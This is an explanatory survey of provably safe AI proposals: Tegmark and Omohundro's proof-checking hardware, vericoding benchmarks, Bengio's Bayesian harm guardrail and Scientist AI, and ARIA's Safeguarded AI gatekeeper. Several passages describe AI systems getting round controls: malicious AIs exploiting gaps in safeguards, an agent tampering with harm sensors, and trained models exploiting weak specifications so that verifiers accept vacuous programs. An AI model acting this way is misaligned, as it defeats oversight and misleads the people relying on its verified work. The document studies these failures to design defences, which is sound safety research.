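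A demonstration in the first half of 2023, run with a conservation organisation in Colombia, applied this to land use. The agents combined satellite images with reports from local projects to predict the condition of each plot and, in some cases, recommend what to do. Its developers lacked the money to turn it into a product. Frequent correction is a good way to improve a model of a farm, where mistakes are usually survivable. But *Gaia Network* offers no proof that an action is safe before an agent takes it, so it lacks the guarantee Dalrymple wanted. LessWrong's page calls it a variant of an open agency architecture that doesn't directly descend from Dalrymple's.

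In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his original post saying that his plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK government, had made the post largely outdated. He no longer used "OAA" as a proper name, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

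## Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

Dalrymple wanted a verifier to check an AI's plans against a model of the whole world. In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed starting with individual programs and machines, such as a computer chip that runs only software with a proof of safety. They subtitled their paper "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly everything people can.

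Omohundro had been arguing since 2011 that engineers should build up from small, proved systems. He and Tegmark now assumed that some powerful AIs would be malicious, or would work for malicious people. They thought training AI to follow human preferences was valuable but inadequate, because people can copy and alter models. A language model that Meta had shared with researchers leaked within a week, and someone soon turned another openly available model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

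### Why proof might be the only path

Their argument has six steps:

1. An adversary much more intelligent than people will probably get past any safeguard that only makes harm difficult.
2. No adversary, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or break a law of physics.
3. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
4. A powerful enough AI may find that way, and a malicious one will then use it.
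5. People therefore need technology that has a proof of safety. They also need to check the proof, because an adversary can fake any other kind of evidence.
6. So proof is the only path to AGI that people can control.

The word "only" depends on the third step, which Tegmark and Omohundro base on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a machine's description doesn't imply that the machine is safe, the machine is unsafe in some situation that fits the description.

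For a fully described computer with finitely many states, a program could in principle examine every state the computer can reach. If it found an unsafe state, it would have found an attack. Otherwise, the completed search would prove the computer safe. But a device with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof that a device is safe may exist without anyone ever finding it.

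The step is weaker for physical systems, because any description of the world leaves things out. The description may allow an unsafe situation that is impossible in reality, or miss one that is possible. An adversary can't break the laws of physics, but it can exploit differences between the hardware and the engineers' model, as in the attack through a shared instruction cache that Omohundro had described earlier.

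There is also a large gap between the third step and the fourth. Suppose a door opens only for a random key of 128 binary digits. Nobody can prove that a burglar without the key will stay out, since the burglar might guess it. The owner can, however, prove a bound on the probability of a correct guess. Someone who makes a billion guesses a second for a thousand years has about one chance in 10^19 of succeeding. Tegmark and Omohundro say researchers should develop, among other things, methods for proving such bounds.

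The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that only a proof can guarantee safety. This is almost true by definition, and it leaves open how much other safeguards could reduce the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes make this weaker claim themselves, writing that their approach may be the only "guaranteed solution to the control problem". In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, Tegmark (2023) proposed outlawing AGI that lacked at least quantitative safety bounds. He compared this to the ban on selling drugs whose rate of side effects is unknown.

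### Proofs enforced by hardware

Proof-carrying code gives no protection if a malicious user skips the proof check, so Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware to enforce the check. Chips would run only code that came with a proof of compliance, and governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build such chips.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed controlling physical actions with "provable contracts", secure devices that check a formal rule before allowing an action. A contract might let a drone take off only with a proof that its flight is safe. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

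Tegmark and Omohundro described how requiring proofs of safety could stop a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design software would need a proof that the molecule was harmless, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would each need a proof before operating. The group would have to defeat every barrier, although the same mistake about which viruses are dangerous might affect them all. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

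Some useful rules are much simpler and can be specified without mentioning human values. For example, a chip could require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running. If the tokens expired quickly, whoever issued them could shut down an AI by withholding new ones.

### A challenge problem: detecting tampering

All of this fails if someone can open the device and replace the part that checks proofs, so one of the paper's challenge problems is to create provable formal models of tamper detection.

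A protected device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would state which readings should make it warn other devices and which should make it erase its cryptographic keys. A DNA synthesiser that had erased its keys could no longer authorise any work. In some cases the device might also destroy dangerous chemicals or burn out its own components, so that an intruder would gain nothing by capturing it.

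Attackers can exploit these defences. If shaking a synthesiser makes it erase its keys, someone can disable a hospital's machines by shaking them. An attacker with enough energy can also destroy any device. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore wanted the wider network to stay secure when individual devices fail.

Ideally, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. To write one, engineers would need to identify every way into the device, including any that nobody has tried. A proof against a specified list of attacks seems much more achievable, and they also describe the goal that way.

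### Turning a neural network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful deployed systems would generally be ordinary software rather than neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. They argued that networks are valuable because they can learn, and that ordinary software can run what they have learned just as efficiently. To produce that software, either the AI would write its own knowledge as code, or a second AI would examine the network and extract the algorithm. They worried that the first method might work only for an AI already at the level of AGI, which could be too late.

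In the 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the network's training data.

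Addition is an unusually favourable case, because people know a short algorithm for it and can define the right answer exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good translation or a correct medical diagnosis. A program extracted from a network that does these tasks might be easier to read than the network, but engineers would still need a precise specification to prove that the program meets.

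### Early objections

Readers discussed the paper online in October 2023, and one of its authors replied. The readers' main objection concerned specifications. One reader argued that nobody could define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" precisely enough to prove that an AI would never help terrorists spread a virus. Even a simple statement like "this picture shows a dog" is as hard to define formally as the pedestrians in Seshia and colleagues' work, so people would have to trust whatever a trained network had learned.

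The author replied that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, programs shouldn't leak private information or write outside their own memory, and vehicles shouldn't crash into things. Early contracts would probably be digital versions of rules people already follow, such as those for biological laboratories. This is a good answer for memory errors, which programmers can define exactly, but it is less convincing for laboratories, because their rules rely on trained staff to recognise a dangerous organism.

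Another reader asked who would write the specifications. If an AI wrote them, people would have to trust that AI, and the specifications might be as hard to understand as a neural network. The author answered that anyone can check a proof without trusting its source, but this didn't address the question about specifications. In the paper, people would write the specifications, with AI helping them notice missing requirements.

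The reviewer who began the discussion pointed out that developers would use neural networks to discover new algorithms, but training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. If chips ran only proved software, training would have to stop unless someone could prove that nothing dangerous could escape from the training run. The reviewer still gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world agreed to require it, though getting that agreement seemed much harder.

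### Many devices or one world model

The proposal has a practical advantage over the Open Agency Architecture because engineers can start before anyone has modelled the whole world. A verified lock or messaging program is useful by itself, and its specification can be short. Dalrymple's planner can't provide its main guarantee until its builders have a world model that covers everything relevant to the planner's plans.

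But many local guarantees may not guarantee safety globally. Dalrymple had worried that AIs might acquire nearly all the means of production through individually harmless transactions, and a device that checks one transaction at a time would approve each of them. A single world model could in principle reveal the cumulative effect, if the specification ruled it out. The device-based plan also depends on very wide adoption, since one factory making unrestricted chips would give a malicious AI somewhere to run.

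Both proposals let untrusted AIs search for proofs while people keep control of the checker. The two groups knew each other's work at least informally, since Omohundro thanked Dalrymple in the paper for helpful discussions.

### From vibe coding to vericoding

Tegmark (2025) focused on software in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*. In "vibe coding", someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it, which may have bugs. In what he called "vericoding", a person writes a formal specification and an AI produces the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

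The figures come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Tegmark co-wrote. They gave nine language models thousands of specifications, usually with five attempts at each, and showed them the verifier's error messages after a failure. The reported rates count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best individual models did less well:

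| Language | At least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark also said that the success rate on a simpler task, proving existing code correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% figure is for one model, while the 96% figure combines several. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

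He conjectured that as neural networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code. If so, superintelligent AI might be easier to control than today's systems. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it supplies a specification for every task. It measures how well models can write a program when someone has already defined the right answer.

### Vericoding in 2026

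The 2025 scores soon became outdated, partly because the test had given the models little help. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) repeated 423 of the Lean tasks. With five attempts and no extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved. When Yao added extended reasoning, a record of its earlier attempts and the ability to search Lean's mathematical library, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with fifty.

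Many of the original tasks were also easy. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The Dafny verifier accepted 55.8% of its answers, but the 40.3% excludes those that assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

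By then models were much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that, on another set of Rust problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% but completed the proof for only 13.95% when given correct code and a specification.

Results improved quickly in the autumn. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) proved or refuted the statement in each of the 189 tasks in Verina, one of the collections in Tegmark's benchmark. It also proved 1,054 of 2,000 harder statements about Rust programs, with half an hour for each. In November, Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, asked models to verify 159 existing Rust programs. Claude Opus 5.5 verified 73.0% of them, including half of the harder ones, while the older Opus 4.5 verified 3.8%.

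Li and Wang made the proofs easier by replacing much of the computer's arithmetic with ideal mathematics. In ideal arithmetic 200 + 100 is always 300, but a program that stores each number in eight binary digits can't represent anything above 255. A proof about the idealised program may therefore not hold for the real one, just as a proof that relies on an inaccurate world model may not hold in the real world.

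Weak specifications were a more persistent problem. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined a method for generating verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the answers to one set of problems, but about 95% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish.

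Adding such a statement helps only if it is strong enough. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their own system required every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

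Training can make models better at exploiting such gaps. In another thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models when the Dafny verifier accepted their programs. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their answers, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

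In the 2025 talk, Tegmark said that his collaborators were verifying Signal and that it would become the first formally verified messaging app. Tan built a benchmark from the verification of a cryptographic library that Signal uses. A proof in the benchmark may depend on many other parts of the code. The first results, in May 2026, were weak.

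## Yoshua Bengio's cautious scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposed that a neural network learn its world model from data. Because data rarely determine which model is right, the network would keep many models and estimate how dangerous an action is under each. Dalrymple, by contrast, wanted people to review every part of a world model, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted them to write a specification for every device.

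### From AI scientists to a cautious AI

In May 2023, Bengio's *AI Scientists* described an AI modelled on a physicist who reads everything but never does an experiment. It would propose theories to explain the data, but have no goals and take no actions. Bengio argued that people could benefit greatly from such a system without solving the alignment problem. He suggested banning powerful autonomous AI unless someone had proved it safe.

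The same post described another network, trained by the first, that answers questions. Bengio called this network the "AI Agent". A user can ask it how to achieve a goal, and following its answers turns the system into an agent. Critics of earlier proposals for AI "tools" had argued that people would do this because agents are more useful. Bengio regarded stopping them as a political problem.

For AI that does act, Bengio proposed estimating the probability of major harm before each action and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people. He worried that a network trained in the ordinary way may settle on one theory when several fit the data. Suppose patients who take a drug recover more often than others. The drug may work, or doctors may be giving it to healthier patients. More records of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations, and a network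 that has settled on the wrong one may be confident in it.

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, developed the check in February 2024. This is the version that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. It works as follows:

1. The system represents theories as computer programs and gives each a prior probability, which could halve with every extra bit of length.
2. It multiplies each prior by how well the theory explains the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior.
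3. When an AI proposes an action, the system searches for a plausible theory that predicts major harm.
4. If it finds one, it rejects the action.

If the true theory is among the plausible ones, proving that no plausible theory predicts harm would show that the action is safe. Plans in Dalrymple's architecture also had to pass under every model, but his design didn't weight the models by evidence.

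Bengio wanted people to describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the AI to consider every plausible interpretation. He avoided defining harm through labelled examples because a network could fit the examples too closely and miss the idea behind them.

### What "convergent" means

No computer can go through all possible programs, so Bengio proposed training a large neural network to approximate the posterior. The data and the prior determine the posterior exactly, so more training can bring the network closer to it even without more data. The safety bound is "convergent" because the estimate should approach an exact upper bound on the risk as computing power grows and algorithms improve, though at any given time it is still an approximation. Bengio was proposing a research programme and did not promise a finished proof.

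The network can give a theory slightly the wrong weight, which engineers can measure and allow for. It can also give substantial weight to an implausible theory, which only makes it too cautious. The serious danger is that it gives almost no weight to a plausible theory. Sampling theories from the network won't reveal this error, because the network almost never generates that theory.

Bengio suggested searching for theories with a second, more exploratory generator and making sure the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. It might then miss only theories that people had missed too. That would be reassuring for familiar hazards, but less so for an AI doing new science. He also hoped that a network might prove that no plausible theory predicts harm. Dalrymple planned to explore this approach at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Bengio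 later joined his programme.

### An example with three theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, expressed the idea as theorems. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' views may let the majority outvote the one who correctly foresees a disaster. Listening to the most worried member avoids this, but that member may be much less credible than the others.

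Suppose an AI at a chemical plant proposes raising the temperature of a reactor, and three theories fit the data:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 0.25 | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.05 | 50% | 2.5% |

The weighted average is the sum of the last column, about 3.1%. The worst case is 50%, but it falls to 2% if the operators ignore theory C.

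Bengio and colleagues decide which theories to keep with a cut-off, α. They list the theories from heaviest to lightest and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight up to and including it. Theory A always stays. Theory B stays if α is at most 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, and theory C stays if α is at most 0.05. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories. The table shows its verdict when the operators tolerate a 1% or a 3% risk:

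| Method | Estimated risk | 1% limit | 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 (keeps A, B and C) | 50% | Block | Block |
| α = 0.1 (keeps A and B) | 2% | Block | Allow |
| α = 0.5 (keeps A only) | 0.1% | Allow | Allow |
| Weighted average | 3.1% | Block | Block |

With a 3% limit and α at 0.1, the worst-case method, which is meant to be cautious, allows an action that a simple average would block. The method is cautious only if the cut-off keeps the theories that predict harm.

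### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that the true theory is among them, and that its prior is above zero. They also assume that the system calculates the posterior exactly.

The simplest theorem covers independent observations from a process that never changes. If the theories all make different predictions, the weight of the true one approaches 1 as data accumulate. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability will give a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's. In the example, theory C has the largest product, so the estimate is 50%. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and it doesn't cover an AI whose actions change what it observes next.

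Bengio and colleagues therefore proved another result that allows observations to depend on earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The proof relies on the fact that 1 divided by this weight never rises on average. If the three theories have equal priors, this reciprocal starts at 3. The chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%, because a higher chance would push its average above 3. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's weight always stays above 1/60. Theory C's weight of 1/20 is above that limit, so the operators can't dismiss it.

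So if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cut-off never removes the true theory. The highest harm probability among the remaining theories is then a valid upper bound on the real risk. For 95% confidence in the example, α must be below 1/60, which keeps all three theories, so the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 0.1, the confidence is less than 70%.

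A weaker version of the bound needs no cut-off. It divides the largest product, 2.5%, by 1/60. The result, 150%, is useless because no probability exceeds 100%.

The guarantee requires more caution when there are many theories. If the true theory is a program 100 bits long with a prior of 2^−100, then 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 × 10^−32. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out could then block an action. The operators also can't calculate the right α, because it depends on the prior of the true theory and they don't know which theory is true.

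In his summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio emphasises that the approach needs "only" unlimited computation in the limit, not unlimited data. That is true of the theorem with the cut-off, which holds after every observation, but not of the simpler theorem.

### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards and has 1,024 theories about those rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, an explosion ends the game. The game imitates a business in which pursuing profit conflicts with safety.

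Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the agent died often. Values in between performed roughly like the weighted average, and sometimes produced both more deaths and lower rewards. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated it.

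Even a guardrail that used the true theory led to many deaths when it allowed a 10% risk of death at each step, which over 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying.

The theorems also suggest a defence against an AI that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when a sensor records it. The two fit the data equally well while the sensor works. If the sensor fails, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. But with a low enough α, both theories are still in the set before the first failure. If the correct theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

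Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- How can the system avoid greatly overestimating harm and blocking useful actions?
- How can it approximate the posterior efficiently?
- How can it quickly find a plausible theory that predicts harm?
- Can it use partial theories, given that a complete theory of the world is too large to handle?
- How can it turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a definite probability?
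- How should it allow for the network's own errors, especially if the agent has learned to exploit them?

The last problem is particularly serious for a guardrail on a very capable agent. The theorems bound the risk from not knowing which theory is true, but they don't bound the risk that an agent will exploit errors in the network's approximation by searching for actions the network wrongly rates as safe.

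### Scientist AI and LawZero

By 2025 Bengio was presenting the guardrail as one use of a larger system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. It would help human scientists, act as a guardrail by checking the actions of AI agents, and assist research on building superintelligent AI safely. They argued that an AI can understand agents without being an agent itself. To keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent, they proposed, among other measures, a training objective that didn't depend on interactions with the real world.

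In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build this system. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* cites a reported US$30 million in initial donations and a later grant from the Gates Foundation. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which matters because its method is supposed to become safer with more computation. In September Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

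Bengio told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". That summer, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor is a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, and two features of its training are meant to keep it honest.

Contextualization separates facts from what people say about them. If an engineer writes that a dam is safe, the training data record that she wrote it, and the Predictor must infer whether the dam is safe. It can then treat people's lies and ambitions as evidence to explain instead of learning to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm.

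The other is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its predictions cause. For example, if the Predictor forecasts a bank run and publishing the forecast starts one, developers who then kept the version with the best record would be selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, but they allow developers to add the bank run to later training data only as an ordinary observation.

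Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem bounds the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

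The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually over many questions, and few networks would do that by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training directly favours dangerous Predictors. But a single hidden goal could cause a network to make all those coordinated errors, so such networks may be less rare than a count of the separate errors suggests. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors would still have to form a rare pattern, whatever caused them. The size of C and R still has to be established for an actual network.

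They also changed the guardrail. The 2026 version compares the predicted probability of harm if the system answers or acts with the probability if it does nothing. It uses the Predictor's probabilities, which approximate the weighted average over theories instead of the worst case. In the chemical plant example, that average would be about 3.1%. This prevents a far-fetched theory from blocking an answer or action on its own, but it loses the 2024 theorem's protection when the true theory has little weight.

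The new theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation, misuse of the Predictor, or agents built on it. It measures safety against the posterior, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will miss it. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore places Scientist AI within a wider system. When an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the system compares the predicted risks with preset limits before allowing the patch. The system also relies on independent verification and operational controls.

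## The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a British government programme with a budget of £59 million. ARIA hired Dalrymple to design and run it, and he used it to turn the main ideas of his Open Agency Architecture into working tools. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) suggested that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let powerful AI bring benefits without causing harm. The programme's thesis followed in February 2024, and Bengio became scientific director that August.

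### From one world model to many

The 2022 design needed a world model broad enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, initially required only a model of the "task-relevant aspects of the real world". For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the model would cover power stations, cables and demand, but not elections. The safety specification could also be narrower, limiting the risk from one system rather than describing a future in which humanity would probably survive, as it had in 2022.

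Dalrymple kept most of the rest, including human review of the world model, Knightian uncertainty and bargaining over acceptable risks. He dropped the rule that agents must stop after a fixed period, which had been one of his main assumptions in 2022.

He also wanted models from different fields to fit together because, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Many small models might then grow into a larger world model. Until they did, a proof about the grid would not reveal harm that built up across several industries.

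### How the gatekeeper works

The gatekeeper is a procedure for building an AI system and proving that it meets its safety specification before anyone deploys it. It starts with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, and adapts copies of it for different jobs:

1. Specialists and AI assistants write the world model and the safety specification, and people check every change.
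2. A training process turns another copy of the frontier model into a controller for the task, in a form that is easier to verify.
3. A further copy searches for a proof certificate showing that the controller's risk stays below the agreed limit in every condition the world model allows.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. If the search turns up a case in which the controller fails, the training process can use it as a new example.
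5. Representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy the controller.

Dalrymple limited the AIs that help write the world model and the specification to roughly human ability, because people must be able to judge their work. The AIs that train the controller and search for proofs could be far more capable than people, since the checker would catch their mistakes.

Proving things about a whole network in advance may be too hard, so he also described a version that checks each action while the system runs. Before the controller acts, a verifier must show that a simpler backup controller could still very probably bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over. This is safe because the verifier had already shown, before the previous action, that the backup could very probably recover.

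### A certificate for a battery

An invented example shows why a certificate can be easy to check. An AI manages a hospital's backup supply, a battery that currently holds five units of energy and has room for many more. According to the world model, the battery has at most a 10% chance of losing a unit in any given hour, and otherwise gains one. The specification allows at most a 0.01% chance that the battery ever runs out.

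The proof-searching AI proposes a score that is 1 when the battery is empty and is divided by 9 for each unit stored. With five units, the score is 1/59,049. If the battery loses a unit in 10% of hours and gains one in the rest, the score is multiplied by 9 after a loss and divided by 9 after a gain. On average, it is multiplied by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1 each hour. With a smaller chance of loss, this average is below 1.

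The score therefore never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 can't exceed its starting value. (Bengio and colleagues used the same reasoning to bound the weight of the true theory.) The battery has at most a 0.0017% chance of running out, which meets the specification. Finding a suitable score may take ingenuity, but a checker can confirm that it works with a line of arithmetic. The proof also covers every loss rate up to 10%, even if the rate changes from hour to hour, so nobody has to guess the exact rate.

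If the battery really loses a unit 20% of the time, its chance of running out is about 0.1%, ten times the limit. Dalrymple therefore wanted monitors to compare incoming data with the assumptions behind the proof.

The specification also has to define which harms count as the AI's fault. Dalrymple's example limits the probability of harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The controller then isn't blamed for a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway. But if "nothing" means leaving the grid without a controller, and the grid would then collapse, a reckless controller could pass because hardly anyone would have been safe without it. A more sensible comparison might be with the grid's existing human operators.

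### Three doubts and a budget

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common doubt about verified AI:

| Technical area | Doubt | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools that let specialists who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, and a checker for proofs |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would cost too much to be competitive | A trained controller that outperforms existing ones in simulation and has proved safety bounds |
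| Applications | Companies would use ordinary AI anyway | A verified system at work in a real organisation |

ARIA would publish the scaffolding as open-source software. Dalrymple wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret at first, because a method for making an AI obey any specification could also make it obey a harmful one. Companies in the applications area could own what they built.

He looked for applications in industries with well-understood science, existing controllers to compare against and a strong need for reliability. The systems also had to be predictable in principle, and ideally difficult only because they had "a lot of moving parts". Electricity was an obvious candidate. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration,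 but they exclude many of the areas where a world model would be hardest to write. A verified grid controller would provide little evidence that anyone could verify an AI that runs a company or does new biology.

ARIA began by offering £3.5 million for theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 theory projects, whose leaders were to write a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. One leader was Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on uncertainty Dalrymple had drawn on in 2022. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) puts the funding for the software platform and its interfaces at £14.2 million, enough for three to six teams. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine teams would work on applications. One of these, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed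 more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how drugs reach patients.

Bengio was to advise on the whole programme, especially machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) notes that his cautious scientist AI and Dalrymple's gatekeeper both appear in the position paper the two had co-written that May. The programme was a chance to test the paper's idea. Dalrymple had largely skipped the small experiments he planned in 2023, but he now had money for researchers and a way to compare verified AI with what industries already used.

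### Why rivals might agree to verify

Dalrymple also had a theory of how verified AI could become an international norm. If enough scientists came to believe that it was feasible and profitable, he argued, rival countries and companies might each find it in their interest to use powerful AI only inside verified systems. He supported this with a simple game between two players. Each either restricts itself to verified AI or races ahead with unrestricted AI. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with AI that turns out well, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. One player's expected payoffs are:

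| | Other player verifies | Other player races |
|---|---|---|
| **Verify** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Race** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If each player expects the other to verify, neither has a reason to break the agreement, since verifying yields 0.66 and racing only 0.51. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, since racing then yields 0.28 and verifying only 0.08. The players therefore need a way to trust each other. Dalrymple hoped that they could check certificates from each other's AI systems, perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it.

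The payoffs depend heavily on his assumptions. He gave unrestricted AI a 50% chance of causing an accident and verified AI a 0.6% chance. He assumed that the restrictions would last ten years, during which verified AI would earn about 17% of what unrestricted AI could. He chose 50% as a "minimally confident" figure rather than estimating it from evidence. If unrestricted AI's accident chance is 30% instead, racing against a player who verifies is worth about 0.70, and the agreement fails. It also fails if the restrictions have to last 20 years, because verifying together is then worth only about 0.46, less than the 0.50 a player could get by racing alone.

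So the argument works only if people believe that unrestricted AI is very dangerous and that verified AI can make the world safe fairly soon. The programme could at best provide evidence about the second belief and about the profits from verified AI. The game also has only two players, and an agreement among many would be harder to maintain.

### ARIA stops the machine-learning strand

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. In its call for expressions of interest, ARIA (2024) required "highly robust governance mechanisms" to keep the organisation's decisions in line with the interests of humanity. Up to five teams received funding to write full proposals over three and a half months.

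In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the competition. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably not select any of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

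The cancellation reflected Dalrymple's expectation that others would do the work sooner, and he still believed in the gatekeeper. It is not evidence either way about whether verified controllers are possible, because the organisation that was meant to build them never started.

His forecast was also more convincing for writing proofs and world models than for training controllers. AI companies have good commercial reasons to build models that write software and proofs, and a model that can do both should also be able to help write world models. But the companies have less reason to train controllers that are easy to verify, because chatbots and coding assistants don't need them. ARIA's decision therefore left the doubt about competitiveness largely unresolved. It also meant that the owners of frontier models, rather than a non-profit with a public mission, would control the AI the programme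 relied on.

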